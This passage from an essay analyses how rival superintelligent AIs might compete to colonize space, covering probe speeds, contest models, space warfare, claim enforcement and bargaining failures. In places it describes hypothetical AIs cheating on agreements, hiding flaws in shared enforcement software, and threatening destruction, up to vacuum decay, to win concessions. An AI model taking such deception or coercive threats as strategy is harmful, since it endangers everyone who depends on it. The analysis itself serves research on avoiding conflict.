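| 0.999 | 22.4 | 21.4 | 1,001 | 9.1 |
| 0.9999 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 1,000.1 | 0.9 |

Increasing a probe's speed from 0.9 to 0.99 of light speed takes 4.7 times as much energy and saves about 100 million years. Increasing it from 0.99 to 0.999 takes 3.5 times as much energy again and saves about 9 million more. Even with unlimited fuel, a probe could arrive only 100,000 years before the one in the last row.

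For a civilization with no rivals, a delay of that length hardly matters. The expansion of the universe puts roughly one ten-billionth of the reachable matter out of reach each year. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach about 4 billion galaxies, so each year of delay puts less than one galaxy out of reach. Christiano also doubts that faster colonization matters much in itself, because present decisions would move its start by only decades, while astronomical events take far longer. But if the first civilization to land in a galaxy keeps it, a rival that arrives 100,000 years later loses as much as if it had arrived 100 million years later.

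Speed also affects how far a probe can get. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, found that refuelling stops can partly make up for a slower launch. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched at half the speed of light can reach galaxies 4 billion light-years away if it coasts, or 7.5 billion if it stops every billion years to get back up to speed. A coasting probe would have to launch at about 0.8 of light speed to get that far. Each stop uses few resources, since the colony there has to relaunch only one probe and some spares.

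### Brakes, dust and heat

A probe that has to stop at its destination needs fuel for braking, and whoever launches it has to accelerate that fuel too. If its engine's exhaust leaves at speed u, the probe must weigh at least

e^((c/u) · artanh(v/c))

times as much as its payload. With a perfect engine, which turns fuel entirely into light, that is 4.4 times the payload at 0.9 of light speed and 14 times at 0.99. Including the braking fuel, the extra speed then takes 15 times the launch energy instead of 4.7.

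Fusion engines do much worse, because their exhaust leaves at only about 0.12 of light speed. To stop a 30-gram payload from 0.9 of light speed, a fusion probe would have to weigh about 7 tonnes. From 0.99, it would have to weigh nearly 140,000 tonnes, and launching it would take about 90,000 times as much energy. A probe might need less fuel if it braked with a magnetic sail. Otherwise, a better engine would help a racer far more than extra fuel would.

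Heavier probes can survive hitting dust at higher speeds. Sandberg estimates the speed limit for a probe by comparing the energy of an impact with the energy needed to break every chemical bond in the probe. He takes 2.5 micrograms as a plausible mass for a dangerous grain. By his formula, a 30-gram probe could survive hitting one at up to 13% of light speed, a 1-kilogram probe at up to 63% and a 10-kilogram probe at up to 97%. Typical grains weigh less than a thousandth as much, and if there were no heavier ones, this limit would hardly matter. Recent results suggest there may be more heavy grains than astronomers had expected, but a probe that carries a lot of braking fuel may be heavy enough to survive them.

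The thin gas between the stars is also a problem at these speeds. At 0.87 of light speed, it would heat the front of a probe with about 46 kilowatts per square metre, over 30 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A cube one metre across would get hot enough to melt iron at 0.997 of light speed, while a rod of the same length with a front of one square centimetre could reach 0.99995 before getting that hot. Changing only the probe's shape could therefore save a racer about 3.3 million years over a billion light-years.

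These limits apply to probes built from ordinary molecules, and Sandberg says tougher structures may be possible. If they aren't, two rivals with equally good designs will eventually reach the same top speed, and neither will be able to go faster by using more energy.

### How a slightly richer group could take everything

Below that top speed, a small advantage in resources could decide the whole race. Sandberg imagines a group that turns a fraction f of its resources R into probes and uses the rest to launch them, with perfect conversion of mass into energy. The energy available is (1 − f)Rc², and the probes need (γ − 1)fRc². Setting these equal gives γ = 1/f, or

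v = c√(1 − f²).

If half the resources become probes, the probes fly at 0.87 of light speed. If only a tenth do, they fly at 0.995 of light speed, but there are a fifth as many.

Suppose two groups send the same number of identical probes to the same galaxies, and one has 10% more resources. It can give its probes a γ of 11, while the other group can only reach 10. At a distance of a billion light-years, the richer group's probes arrive about 880,000 years earlier. Sandberg assumes that nobody can take a system once someone else has claimed it, so the poorer group gets nothing.

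The poorer group could instead concentrate on fewer targets. Suppose the richer group spreads 60 units of energy evenly over 300 galaxies, while the poorer group spreads its 40 units evenly over 100 of them. The poorer group then has 0.4 units for each of its targets against the richer group's 0.2, and wins all 100. But if the richer group finds out in time, it can put slightly more than 40 units into those 100 galaxies and use the rest to take the other 200. Sandberg's result that the richer group wins everything therefore depends on each group knowing the other's plans. The poorer group has a strong reason to keep its targets secret or choose them at random.

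If the poorer group knew it would lose everywhere, it would gain nothing by racing and might accept a small share. The two sides are more likely to use up resources competing if they are closely matched or can hide what they are doing.

Having more resources also doesn't make a group faster once both groups have reached the top speed. Sandberg expects that they might then gamble on probes that would probably fail, hoping that one would get through first. The richer group could force the other into the riskiest gambles while using its extra resources to settle safe targets.

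### When a later launch arrives first

A faster probe launched later can overtake a slower one. If the first flies at speed v₁ and the second at v₂, waiting d years for the second pays when

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d,

where L is the distance in light-years and the speeds are fractions of light speed. Suppose engineers could raise a probe's speed from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed. For a star ten light-years away, that would be worth waiting 33 days. For one on the other side of the Milky Way, 100,000 light-years away, it would be worth waiting 910 years, and for a galaxy a billion light-years away, 9 million years. Over that last distance, even a gain of one billionth of light speed is worth a year's wait.

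A rush to launch therefore makes most sense for nearby stars. Rivals aiming for distant galaxies would do better to wait until they could no longer improve their probes, but Sandberg points out that the richer group would then win. A poorer group might prefer to launch in secret before the richer one was ready.

A poorer group could also settle nearby systems first and use their resources for a faster launch. In Sandberg's example, a group with 80% of the solar system's resources launches directly to a destination 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival could launch directly at only 0.55 of light speed and would take 361 years. But if the rival first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can arrive after 214 years. The rival arrives first only if it gathers for between 7 and 40 years, because less time would not give it enough speed and more would leave it too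 far behind.

Sandberg calls the direct launch a major strategic mistake, since the richer group could have claimed the nearby stars first. The poorer group also needs time to put its new resources to use. Armstrong and Sandberg had estimated that this would take about 40 years, which is the whole window in this example but would hardly matter over a distance of a million light-years.

Burning nearby stars for speed would use only a small part of the reachable universe, though it sounds like the waste that Hanson described. Sandberg calculates that the mass of one solar system, fully converted, could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to every reachable star at 0.96 of light speed. He also considers an extreme γ of 100 million, at which even the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would start to produce new particles when it hit a probe. If one solar system's resources are enough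 for a launch at a γ of 2, reaching that extreme would take about 100 million systems, or one in 100 trillion of the roughly 10²² stars within reach.

Racers would probably stop long before then, even if their probes could survive such speeds. At a γ of about 19,000, doubling the energy saves only one year over a billion light-years, and random delays could easily be longer.

A superintelligence might also be racing civilizations it has never met, unless the nearest is too far away for either to reach the other. If there is on average one civilization in every cube a billion light-years on each side, the median distance to the nearest is about 550 million light-years. Sandberg advises giving priority to targets at roughly the typical distance between civilizations. Nearer regions are small and probably still free, while someone else will probably have taken the more distant ones already.

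### More ships instead of faster ones

In a 2026 online discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt took a view similar to Sandberg's. He guessed that even rivals who did not negotiate would burn only a small fraction of their resources, because a tiny fraction could send an enormous number of probes at close to top speed. He wasn't very confident and had not looked into it closely.

He was replying to Wei Dai, who had argued that rivals cannot count on copying each other's strategies if competition destroys part of what they compete for. Wei Dai first objected that higher speeds take more and more energy. Another participant answered that once ships are close enough to the speed of light, going faster no longer gives a meaningful advantage. Wei Dai accepted this but said a rival could still gain by sending more colony ships, with warships to escort them.

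To show what he had in mind, he described two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. One burns an amount a of its half on the competition and the other burns b. Each gets a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it burned, so the first player ends up with

U = (0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

If the first player burns slightly more, it loses that much of its own galaxy, and its share of the second grows at a rate of b/(a + b)². It should keep burning more until that rate falls to 1. Both players are in the same position, so a = b and the rate is 1/(4a), which equals 1 when a = 0.25. Each player therefore burns half of what it owns, and together they burn a quarter of the two galaxies. Each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy, when both could have had a whole one by burning nothing.

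Wei Dai solved the game only for two players and one way of dividing the prize. Economists have a standard formula for contests like this that covers other cases. Suppose n equal rivals each burn some amount x, and their shares are proportional to xʳ. The exponent r says how much extra effort buys. With r = 1, as in Wei Dai's game, a player who doubles its effort against an equal rival raises its share from 50% to 67%. With r = 0.1, its share rises only to about 52%. For a prize worth 1, each rival burns

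r(n − 1)/n².

| Rivals | Each burns (r = 1) | All burn together (r = 1) | All burn together (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

As the number of rivals grows, each consumes less, but their total consumption rises. With a hundred rivals and r = 1, they consume almost the whole first galaxy competing for the second. If extra effort gains a rival very little, even a hundred rivals consume only a tenth of the first galaxy.

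Greenblatt's view amounts to saying that r is close to zero. That is plausible for speed once both sides are near the limit, but less clear for the number of probes. Sandberg describes extra probes at the speed limit as lottery tickets. If one group sends a probes, its rival sends b, and every probe has the same chance of landing first, the first group wins with probability a/(a + b), which is Wei Dai's formula with r = 1. So a speed limit alone doesn't end the race, and Sandberg accepts that rivals who gamble like this could use up any amount of resources.

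Sending more probes may eventually stop helping a side claim a star system by arriving first. If each side sends billions, their first arrivals might land within minutes of each other, and a lead of a few minutes might not be enough to secure the system. More probes could then help only by winning a fight, which depends on how hard it is to defend a system against a larger force.

### One large fire or many small ones

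A bigger prize makes each player burn more. In Wei Dai's game, if two or more free galaxies lie ahead instead of one, both players burn everything they own. But if a thousand galaxies lie ahead and the players compete for them only once, the galaxy they burn is about 0.1% of the total.

The loss could be much greater if the winners burn each new galaxy to compete for the next. Wei Dai suggested that probes might be unable to fly directly across the universe, or might lose to competitors that made shorter trips. His example was a limit of ten times the average distance between neighbouring galaxies. The galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan are about 13 million light-years apart on average, so that limit would be around 130 million light-years, or 1% of the distance to the farthest galaxies in the plan.

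Suppose colonists at the front burn everything they hold before each hop, and stop when they reach the edge. Only the galaxies they claimed in the last hop are left. If that hop covered half the distance from the starting point to the edge, seven eighths of the volume survives. If it covered the last 10%, about 27% survives, and if it covered the last 1%, about 3% survives. The colonists could therefore destroy anywhere from a small share of the volume to nearly all of it, depending on how far a probe can usefully fly.

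How much a race would consume also depends on how quickly colonists can burn a galaxy. The other participant doubted that they could do it before the front had moved on, because by the time a colony in the middle had slowed down and begun to harvest much energy, it might be too late for that energy to help. Wei Dai replied that colonists might turn stars directly into energy by feeding matter into small black holes, which give off radiation as they shrink. If this worked quickly, a colony could use much of a star's mass before the race ended, whereas a colony that relied on starlight would still have most of it left.

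The philosopher Toby Ord, who had studied the question the year before, said in the discussion that he used to think Hanson was probably right that settling the galaxy without coordination would squander most of its resources, but had lowered his credence to about 30%. He noted that Hanson never estimated the share lost, which could be less than a millionth and still fit Hanson's papers. For example, colonists might use all the starlight emitted during the race. If the race lasted 10,000 years, that would be a millionth of what a star like the Sun emits over its 10-billion-year lifetime, and that lifetime output is only a small part of the energy in the star's mass.

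Ord's reasons were mostly physical. Extra speed brings sharply diminishing returns and requires more shielding, and stars are hard to use up quickly. Like Armstrong and Sandberg, he thought crossing a galaxy would probably take too few hops for locust-like values to evolve, though he was less sure about travel between galaxies. But he agreed with Wei Dai that rivals might waste a great deal by sending more and more spacecraft to fight over each new system. He did not think anyone had a strong argument either way.

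The 30% is a judgement, not a model result, but it seems reasonable given how much depends on unknown technology. The case against waste is strongest within a galaxy, where probes need few hops. It is weaker between galaxies if long flights prove impractical, and weaker still if each system goes to whoever has the most ships.

A race that used little fuel could still cause a large loss if it made the winners use their resources too early. Sandberg concludes that speed alone would not waste much, but warns that conflict might. The universe is cooling, and a computer in colder surroundings can do more with the same energy. He therefore expects most of the value of resources to come from using them in the far future, and says that using them too early could reduce that value by a factor of 10³⁰. An AI that feared losing its stars might use them up now. Sandberg proposes that the groups settle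 ground rules before they are too far apart to enforce them.

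## Whether claims and agreements could be enforced across space

Ground rules and claims to stars help only if someone can enforce them later. Sandberg, like Hanson, assumes that whoever reaches a system first keeps it. If so, each system leaves the commons once somebody settles it, and its owner can use it slowly. But an owner that might lose its system may have to turn much of it into weapons.

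How much goes into weapons depends on what attack costs compared with defence. Suppose a system is worth 100, its owner spends d of that on defence, and an attacker must spend k times as much as the owner to capture the rest. The attack stops paying once

100 − d ≤ kd, which simplifies to d ≥ 100/(k + 1).

The owner needs to use only 0.1 on defence if attack takes a thousand times as many resources as defence, 50 if they take the same amount, and 91 if attack takes a tenth as many.

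### A war between two galaxies

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025) gives the fullest argument that defence would take few resources. Millidge, who says he is not a physicist, imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each side controls its whole galaxy, and their technology is equal.

A laser would give no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. By Millidge's figures, one galaxy could focus enough power on a spot in the other to blow apart a planet like Earth within milliseconds. But the attacker sees its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably over those 5 million years, but a habitat that randomly changed its speed by one kilometre per second could be about 17 light-years from where the attacker expected it.

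*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, objects that such beams would spread far more than Millidge allows. By the standard formula, infrared light from a mirror 1,000 kilometres across would cover a circle about 58 million kilometres wide by the time it reached the other galaxy. Narrowing the beam to a few hundred kilometres would take a mirror array about as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The critique still concludes that defence probably wins, and weaker lasers would help the defender.

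The attacker could instead launch heavy projectiles at close to the speed of light. These can detect targets as they approach, so moving around offers less protection. But light from the launch arrives first, so a defender who sees it has L(c/v − 1) years of warning, where L is the distance in light-years and v is the projectile's speed.

| Distance (light-years) | Age of a laser's targeting information | Warning of a projectile at 0.9 of light speed | Warning at 0.99 of light speed |
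|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (nearest star) | 8.4 years | 5.6 months | 15 days |
| 100,000 (across the Milky Way) | 200,000 years | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 2.5 million (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

The defender only has to blind a projectile and push it aside, not destroy it. The critique says this is harder than it sounds, and estimates that pushing a million-tonne projectile 100 kilometres off course in its last light-hour would take about 10²⁰ joules, or two months of humanity's present energy use. But getting that projectile to 0.9 of light speed takes about a million times as much energy. The attacker could add decoys or split each projectile into many smaller ones and still be at a large disadvantage.

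Invasion ships would also have to slow down to stop, with their engines pointed at the defender for thousands of years. They would have no factories when they arrived, while the defender would have been building them for millions of years. Millidge concludes that conquest would use up more resources than it gained, so even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would leave its neighbours' galaxies alone.

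This safety depends on avoiding predictable paths, because anything on one is an easy target, including planets and the solar collectors around a star. A careful owner would take its stars apart, store the hydrogen in billions of habitats, and keep changing the habitats' orbits. Spreading out this way slows communication, which is a drawback for an AI that thinks fastest when its parts are close together.

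### Destroying what the invader came for

Sandberg gives a different reason to think that claims would hold. A civilization that can turn matter into energy can also destroy its own resources before an invader gets them. Suppose a system holds 100 units of resources and capturing it uses up 30. The invader would gain 70, but if the owner destroys 80% of the resources first, the invader gets only 20 and loses 10 overall. If the invader expects this, it stays home and the owner destroys nothing.

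A threat to burn a system deters an invader only if the invader believes it. An owner that has already lost gains nothing by burning its system, and might prefer to leave it to an invader that shares some of its aims. The owner would do better to hand the decision beforehand to a machine that will burn the system whatever the owner then prefers, and to prove to its rivals that it has done so. If a rival attacked anyway, the machine would cause the waste that secure claims are supposed to prevent.

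Stars may also be hard to destroy in time. Burning a star is slow, which limits how much a racer can use and would also limit how much an owner could destroy. An invader might therefore lose the factories but still get most of the star's mass. Sandberg makes an exception for invaders with aims other than resources, since one that only wanted its rival gone would not care if the system were ruined.

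### Rivals who start from the same place

Millidge considers a war between galaxies, but rival superintelligences built on Earth would start out in the same solar system. Their borders might later run between neighbouring stars, where Millidge thinks defence has only a small advantage. If a habitat at the nearest star randomly changed its velocity by one kilometre per second, it would be off from the position an attacker expected by less than twice the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Defenders would have only days or months of warning before a fast projectile arrived.

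Attackers may have the advantage in Earth orbit. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking of objects in orbit all favour attack and make conflict more likely. A LessWrong post on space colonization and defensive AI adds that an AI that gained enough resources in space could build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or steer a large asteroid at it. A defender confined to Earth probably could not stop either. Defence therefore seems weakest in the early contest over the Sun's energy, when there is the most to lose.

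In the talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith is surprised by how often people say they are confident that space warfare favours the defender. If it doesn't, those who want to use their resources for something other than weapons may have to keep arming against AIs with locust-like values. Other rivals could agree to limit their weapons, but the locust-like AIs Carlsmith describes would have little reason to do so because they love building weapons.

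One commenter on the talk thought it about 80% likely that defence has the advantage, and therefore that unrestrained competition with locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. This estimate assumes that all the value is lost if attack has the advantage and none is lost otherwise. The commenter reasoned that reaching distant systems in time takes a lot of resources, so the first to arrive can protect a system with a small fraction of the resources it contains. But the commenter acknowledged that the most efficient structures might be too big to dodge attacks, and that an owner that had to do without them would sacrifice a lot of efficiency for its defence.

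The commenter also thought it about 40% likely that someone could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Another reader replied that this contradicted the claim that defence has the advantage. The commenter answered that nobody would gain resources from vacuum decay, so it belongs in a separate category. That is a reasonable way to define the term, but the 20% then leaves out what may be the largest possible loss.

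Defence that took few resources would also make rivals race harder for unclaimed systems, because the winner could expect to keep its prize. In the contest formula given earlier, the resources each rival uses up are proportional to the value of the prize. If owners would otherwise have an even chance of losing a system later, securing their claims would double both the value of getting there first and the resources rivals used up in the race.

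### Fear without bad intentions

Phil Torres argued in *Nautilus* in 2018 that settling space would probably lead to war, even among rivals with no wish to conquer anyone. He expected settlers on different worlds to evolve and modify themselves into different species, with different cultures and ways of thinking. They would find it hard to understand each other and harder to trust each other. Each would arm in case the others attacked, and see the others' weapons as a threat. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

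On Earth, a government can stop the spiral of fear and pre-emptive attack by punishing whoever attacks. Torres thinks space is too large for this to work. Torres's example is the planet Gliese 581 d, which is 20.4 light-years away. Police travelling at a quarter of light speed would take about 80 years to get there. Deterrence would fail too, because with billions of civilizations, a victim might never find out who had attacked it. A civilization that feared a future attack might then decide to strike first.

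The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in supplies, information and the ability to concentrate their forces, and could destroy much of what an attacker wanted. He also argues that plunder makes little sense while there are unclaimed stars. Even if colonists had claimed 99% of the stars in the Milky Way, more than a billion would be left.

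Ćirković also thinks Torres treats very different distances alike. Delays of minutes or hours within the solar system are trivial, and delays of years or decades are like those that ancient empires coped with. Only delays of thousands of years or more would have the effects Torres describes. He calls one of Torres's examples, a weapon that could destroy a galaxy, unreasonable speculation. Pulling all the Milky Way's stars away from one another would take the energy in more than 3,000 stars like the Sun, and the stars would need tens of millions of years to disperse.

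His other main argument is weaker. He expects beings no longer shaped by biological evolution to lose the aggression that came with it. But a machine without inherited aggression can still attack because attacking serves its aims. And if Hanson is right, selection would act on probes as it does on animals.

Torres's argument changes when the rivals are AIs. Each AI might copy its aims to its colonies accurately enough that they never grew apart, but two AIs with different aims would have a reason to mistrust each other from the start. An attacker would be easier to identify among two or three powers than among billions. Striking first would be pointless if the victim could survive and hit back, as Millidge expects a spread-out civilization could. The security dilemma would remain, however, because lasers that deflect projectiles can also attack, and Millidge notes that they look much like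 equipment for sending power between stars.

### Punishment that arrives late

Suppose two AIs agree to leave certain stars alone, and one breaks the agreement ten light-years from the other. The other sees this ten years later. If it then sends a force at 90% of light speed, the force arrives about 11 years after that. If the cheat's capacity has doubled every five years since the breach, it is about 19 times as large by the time the force arrives. At a distance of 1,000 light-years, the force would arrive more than 2,100 years after the breach.

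A patient AI might still fear a punishment 2,100 years away. The bigger problem is that punishing a cheat means attacking it. If defence takes few resources, the cheat can hold what it took as easily as an honest owner can hold its own. This makes claims secure, but it also makes agreements about unclaimed stars hard to enforce by retaliation. The threat of punishment is stronger if attacking takes few resources, but honest owners are then in danger too.

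Agreements would be easier to enforce if the parties built them into their probes before launch, because nobody would then have to punish anyone from far away. Forethought proposes doing this by putting an enforcing AI on every probe. The rules would have to be simple enough for that AI to apply without asking anyone, such as a ban on landing in a star system that someone else has already settled. An AI that secretly launched probes without enforcers could still take unsettled systems, but it couldn't take settled ones if defending them required few resources.

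Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, discusses a similar idea, "treaty bots" that rivals build together to enforce their agreements. But one side might hide a flaw in the shared design. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest but would accept fakes. The winning program could be fooled by an object containing very little nuclear material. Assadi adds that if future AIs resemble today's neural networks, a rival might not learn much from their code about what they will do. That would also be a problem for the proof-based agreements described earlier.

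Assadi also discusses having each party hand over a deposit that it loses if it breaks the agreement. AIs could do this before they parted. It would work for as long as each side valued its deposit more than the gains from cheating, which might not be long if its colonies came to own thousands of stars.

### Three barriers to unwanted competition

Assadi's wider concern is that competition could push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as it may have done when farmers displaced hunter-gatherers. He sees three things that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage large enough that people can ignore their competitors. If such a future is inevitable without any of the three, then its probability is at least

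P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the earlier barriers have failed. Someone who gives a world government and strong coordination even odds, and defence an 80% chance, should therefore put the probability at 5% or more. To get it below 1% with three equally likely barriers, each would need a chance of at least 78%.

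Assadi doubts that anyone can be so confident about defence. It is unclear whether technology will favour defenders in the end, and even if it does, people might have to give up consumption now to get through the competition that comes first. In addition, the third barrier protects only those who already have a place to defend. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands could ignore farmers for thousands of years because they were there before anyone could sail to them.

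### Owners who might be next

AIs might also respect each other's claims even when they could easily override them. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi argues that AIs that own property would hesitate to seize anyone else's, including humans'. His example is Alaska, whose property is worth something like a trillion dollars in total. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, and the Alaskans could not win a war to stop them. Assadi thinks the other states hold back largely because everyone would then wonder whose property would be taken next, and people who expect to lose what they have see little point in working or investing. When the Bolsheviks seized most of Russia's land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by about 80%.

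The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that humans might produce nothing in a world run by AIs. The AIs could then take property only from owners who do no useful work. Assadi replied that there would probably be several generations of AIs with different abilities. The least capable would still be useful when humans no longer were, but they could expect to become obsolete too, so they would not want a rule that allows others to take property from owners who are no longer useful.

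This depends on AIs continuing to become obsolete. Filan pointed out that an AI might instead receive upgrades that kept it useful, and that upgrading a human brain looks much harder. An AI that expected to remain the strongest would also have no reason to fear being next. It might still want the others to keep working and investing, but only if it gained from what they produced.

For that reason, property norms would probably be strongest where the AIs trade a great deal, such as within the solar system. Attack is also easiest there, so the norms would be most useful. AIs in different galaxies would share no markets that a theft could disrupt, but they would hardly need the norms if Millidge is right about defence. Neighbouring stars could be the most dangerous case, because they are too far apart for much trade but close enough for a surprise attack.

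## Whether threats or incompatible aims would prevent an agreement

A surprise attack on a neighbouring star would probably destroy some of what both sides wanted, so two rational rivals should prefer some division of it to a fight. Human governments have the same reason to avoid war, but they still go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked how this could happen even if leaders were rational and suffered the harm of war themselves.

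If both sides would lose something by fighting, there is some settlement that both would prefer to war, as in the race for a star system. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops them from reaching one. Fearon found three possible obstacles: each side has information that it gains by hiding, the sides cannot commit to keeping a deal, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over. Superintelligence might remove some of these obstacles more easily than others.

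### Secrets, broken promises and prizes that won't divide

Suppose two AIs have equal chances of winning a fight over a star system worth 100. Whatever the outcome, the first AI would lose 20 by fighting. The second would lose anything from 0 to 40, with every figure equally likely, and only the second knows how much. The first AI can safely demand 50, because the second cannot expect more than 50 from fighting. But it does better to demand 60. The second AI then gets 40 by accepting, so it fights only if it would lose less than 10 by fighting, and the chance of that is 25%. The first AI gets 60 three quarters of the time and an average of 30 from fighting the rest of the time. That averages 52.5, more than the 50 it could get safely, so it is rational for the first AI to accept a 25% risk of war.

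Talking doesn't remove this risk, because the second AI would claim that fighting would do it little harm whether or not that was true. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence but could not correct the Russians' mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's boasts about its army, and showing them real evidence might have given away Japan's plans.

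AIs that could inspect each other's code would have a way around this. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that can disclose information conditionally. An AI might then reveal a secret only to a rival that had committed not to exploit it. Superintelligences should also learn more from the bargaining itself than human leaders have. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders took an opponent's firmness as a sign that their own side was less likely to win a war.

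Rivals who can't commit to peace may fight even when neither has secrets. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Suppose whichever AI strikes first has an 80% chance of winning a system worth 100, and each side loses 20 in the fighting. A surprise attack is then worth 60 to either AI, so each needs at least 60 to prefer peace, and there is only 100 to divide. If striking first gave only a 65% chance, each would need 45, and they could agree.

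A shift in power can also make a deal impossible. Suppose a star yields 100 units of energy every period, which is worth 1,000 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. One AI has an even chance of winning a war for the star today but only a 20% chance from the next period on. It would lose 100 units in any war, whether or not it won. Fighting now is therefore worth 400 to it. If it waits, its stronger rival will offer only the 100 needed to prevent a war, which is worth 90 today. Even if the rival hands over this period's entire output, waiting is worth only 190. So the declining AI attacks now rather than accept the peace terms it would get later.

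Patience makes this worse, although it helped the users of the fish stock. With a discount factor of 0.5, the star's output is worth only 200, so fighting now is worth nothing to the declining AI, and it would accept this period's output instead. Rival superintelligences could be very patient and grow at very different speeds, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

Transferring some resources shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Orbits close to the Sun could shift power in the same way, since whoever controls them can shade everyone farther out.

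Many of these obstacles would disappear if an AI could prove it would keep a promise. The rising AI could then guarantee its rival a permanent share of the star's output, or give up part of what was making it stronger. The AIs might secure such guarantees by using programs that read each other's code or by jointly building successors, but they would have to set these up before either side decided to strike.

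Fearon finds the last explanation, prizes that cannot be divided, the least convincing. Rivals can usually compensate each other with something else, take turns or draw lots, and Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. An AI might prefer an even chance at the whole prize to a guaranteed half, for example if matter were worth more per kilogram in larger masses. A lottery would give it that chance without a war. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. With a lottery, the difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

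Superintelligence therefore makes a deal easier but doesn't guarantee one. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) likewise argues that greater capabilities might not be enough to prevent conflicts that leave every AI involved worse off. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) says smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but calls the usual arguments for this overconfident.

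### How the more cautious side can lose

Even if the rivals avoid a fight, the terms may favour whoever is more willing to risk one. Wei Dai illustrates this with a game between two players, A and B, in which at most one can win. B cares only about winning. A also wants to win, but would much rather B won than both lost.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
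| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

In a game between two players, A and B, A moves first and can press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both players lose. A can also surrender, which gives B the win, or pass the button to B, who then has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

We can solve the game by starting at the end. If B gets the button, pressing it is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B presses. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

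B gets everything it wanted without anyone pressing the button or anything going to waste. A has the same button with the same odds, but copying B's strategy would leave it worse off than surrendering. B can take the risk because ruin is no worse for it than losing. The strategy-stealing argument works for players whose shares always add up to the same total, but here the payoffs add up to 3, 5 or 0, depending on the outcome.

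The absence of waste also depends on who moves first. If B moved first and passed, A would pass too, because an even chance of each player winning is worth 2.5 to A. Passing is therefore worth only 1.5 to B, so B would press the button for 1.8, and there would be a 40% chance that both players lose. If A could commit to surrendering on its turn, B would pass and win, which would prevent the waste. Both players would be better off, with B getting 3 instead of 1.8 and A getting 2 instead of 1.2. But without a way to bind itself, A would pass instead of surrendering when its turn came.

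Greenblatt replied to Wei Dai that if people had almost completely solved alignment, the contest would be close to constant-sum for anyone who cared mainly about the long run, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. A rival's gain in distant-future resources would be roughly their own loss. He also thought negotiating to prevent a wasteful race would be particularly easy given the values he expected the negotiators to have. Wei Dai answered that easy negotiation doesn't make copying a rival's strategy work, because some parties can credibly threaten to burn down the world and others cannot.

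Both points can be right. How much a reckless AI could extract depends on how much it could destroy. An AI that could ruin only its own star system could threaten little, while one that could trigger vacuum decay might demand almost anything. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) see a similar danger for people who hope to reach a good future through trade between different moral views, because threats could cancel or even reverse the gains.

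### Racing to make the first commitment

An AI that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to an unreasonable demand. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both do this at once, they crash.

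The problem affects agents that look only at the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent makes threats when it expects its rival to give in. It also gives in to credible threats, even if the rival made them only because it could predict that the agent would give in. Each side therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. An AI might respond to a commitment it has only predicted, so the race to commit could start long before the two sides meet. The race pushes them to commit early, when they have thought least about what to commit to.

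In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs both resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what counts as a fair demand. Economists have several definitions of a fair split. Suppose one AI could use all 100 units of a resource and the other could use only 50. The Nash bargaining solution picks the split with the largest product of the two gains, which is 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got, which is about 67 for the first AI and 33 for the second. If each AI has bound itself to fight for the definition that favours it, they go to war over the difference of about 17 units, even though neither meant to bully anyone.

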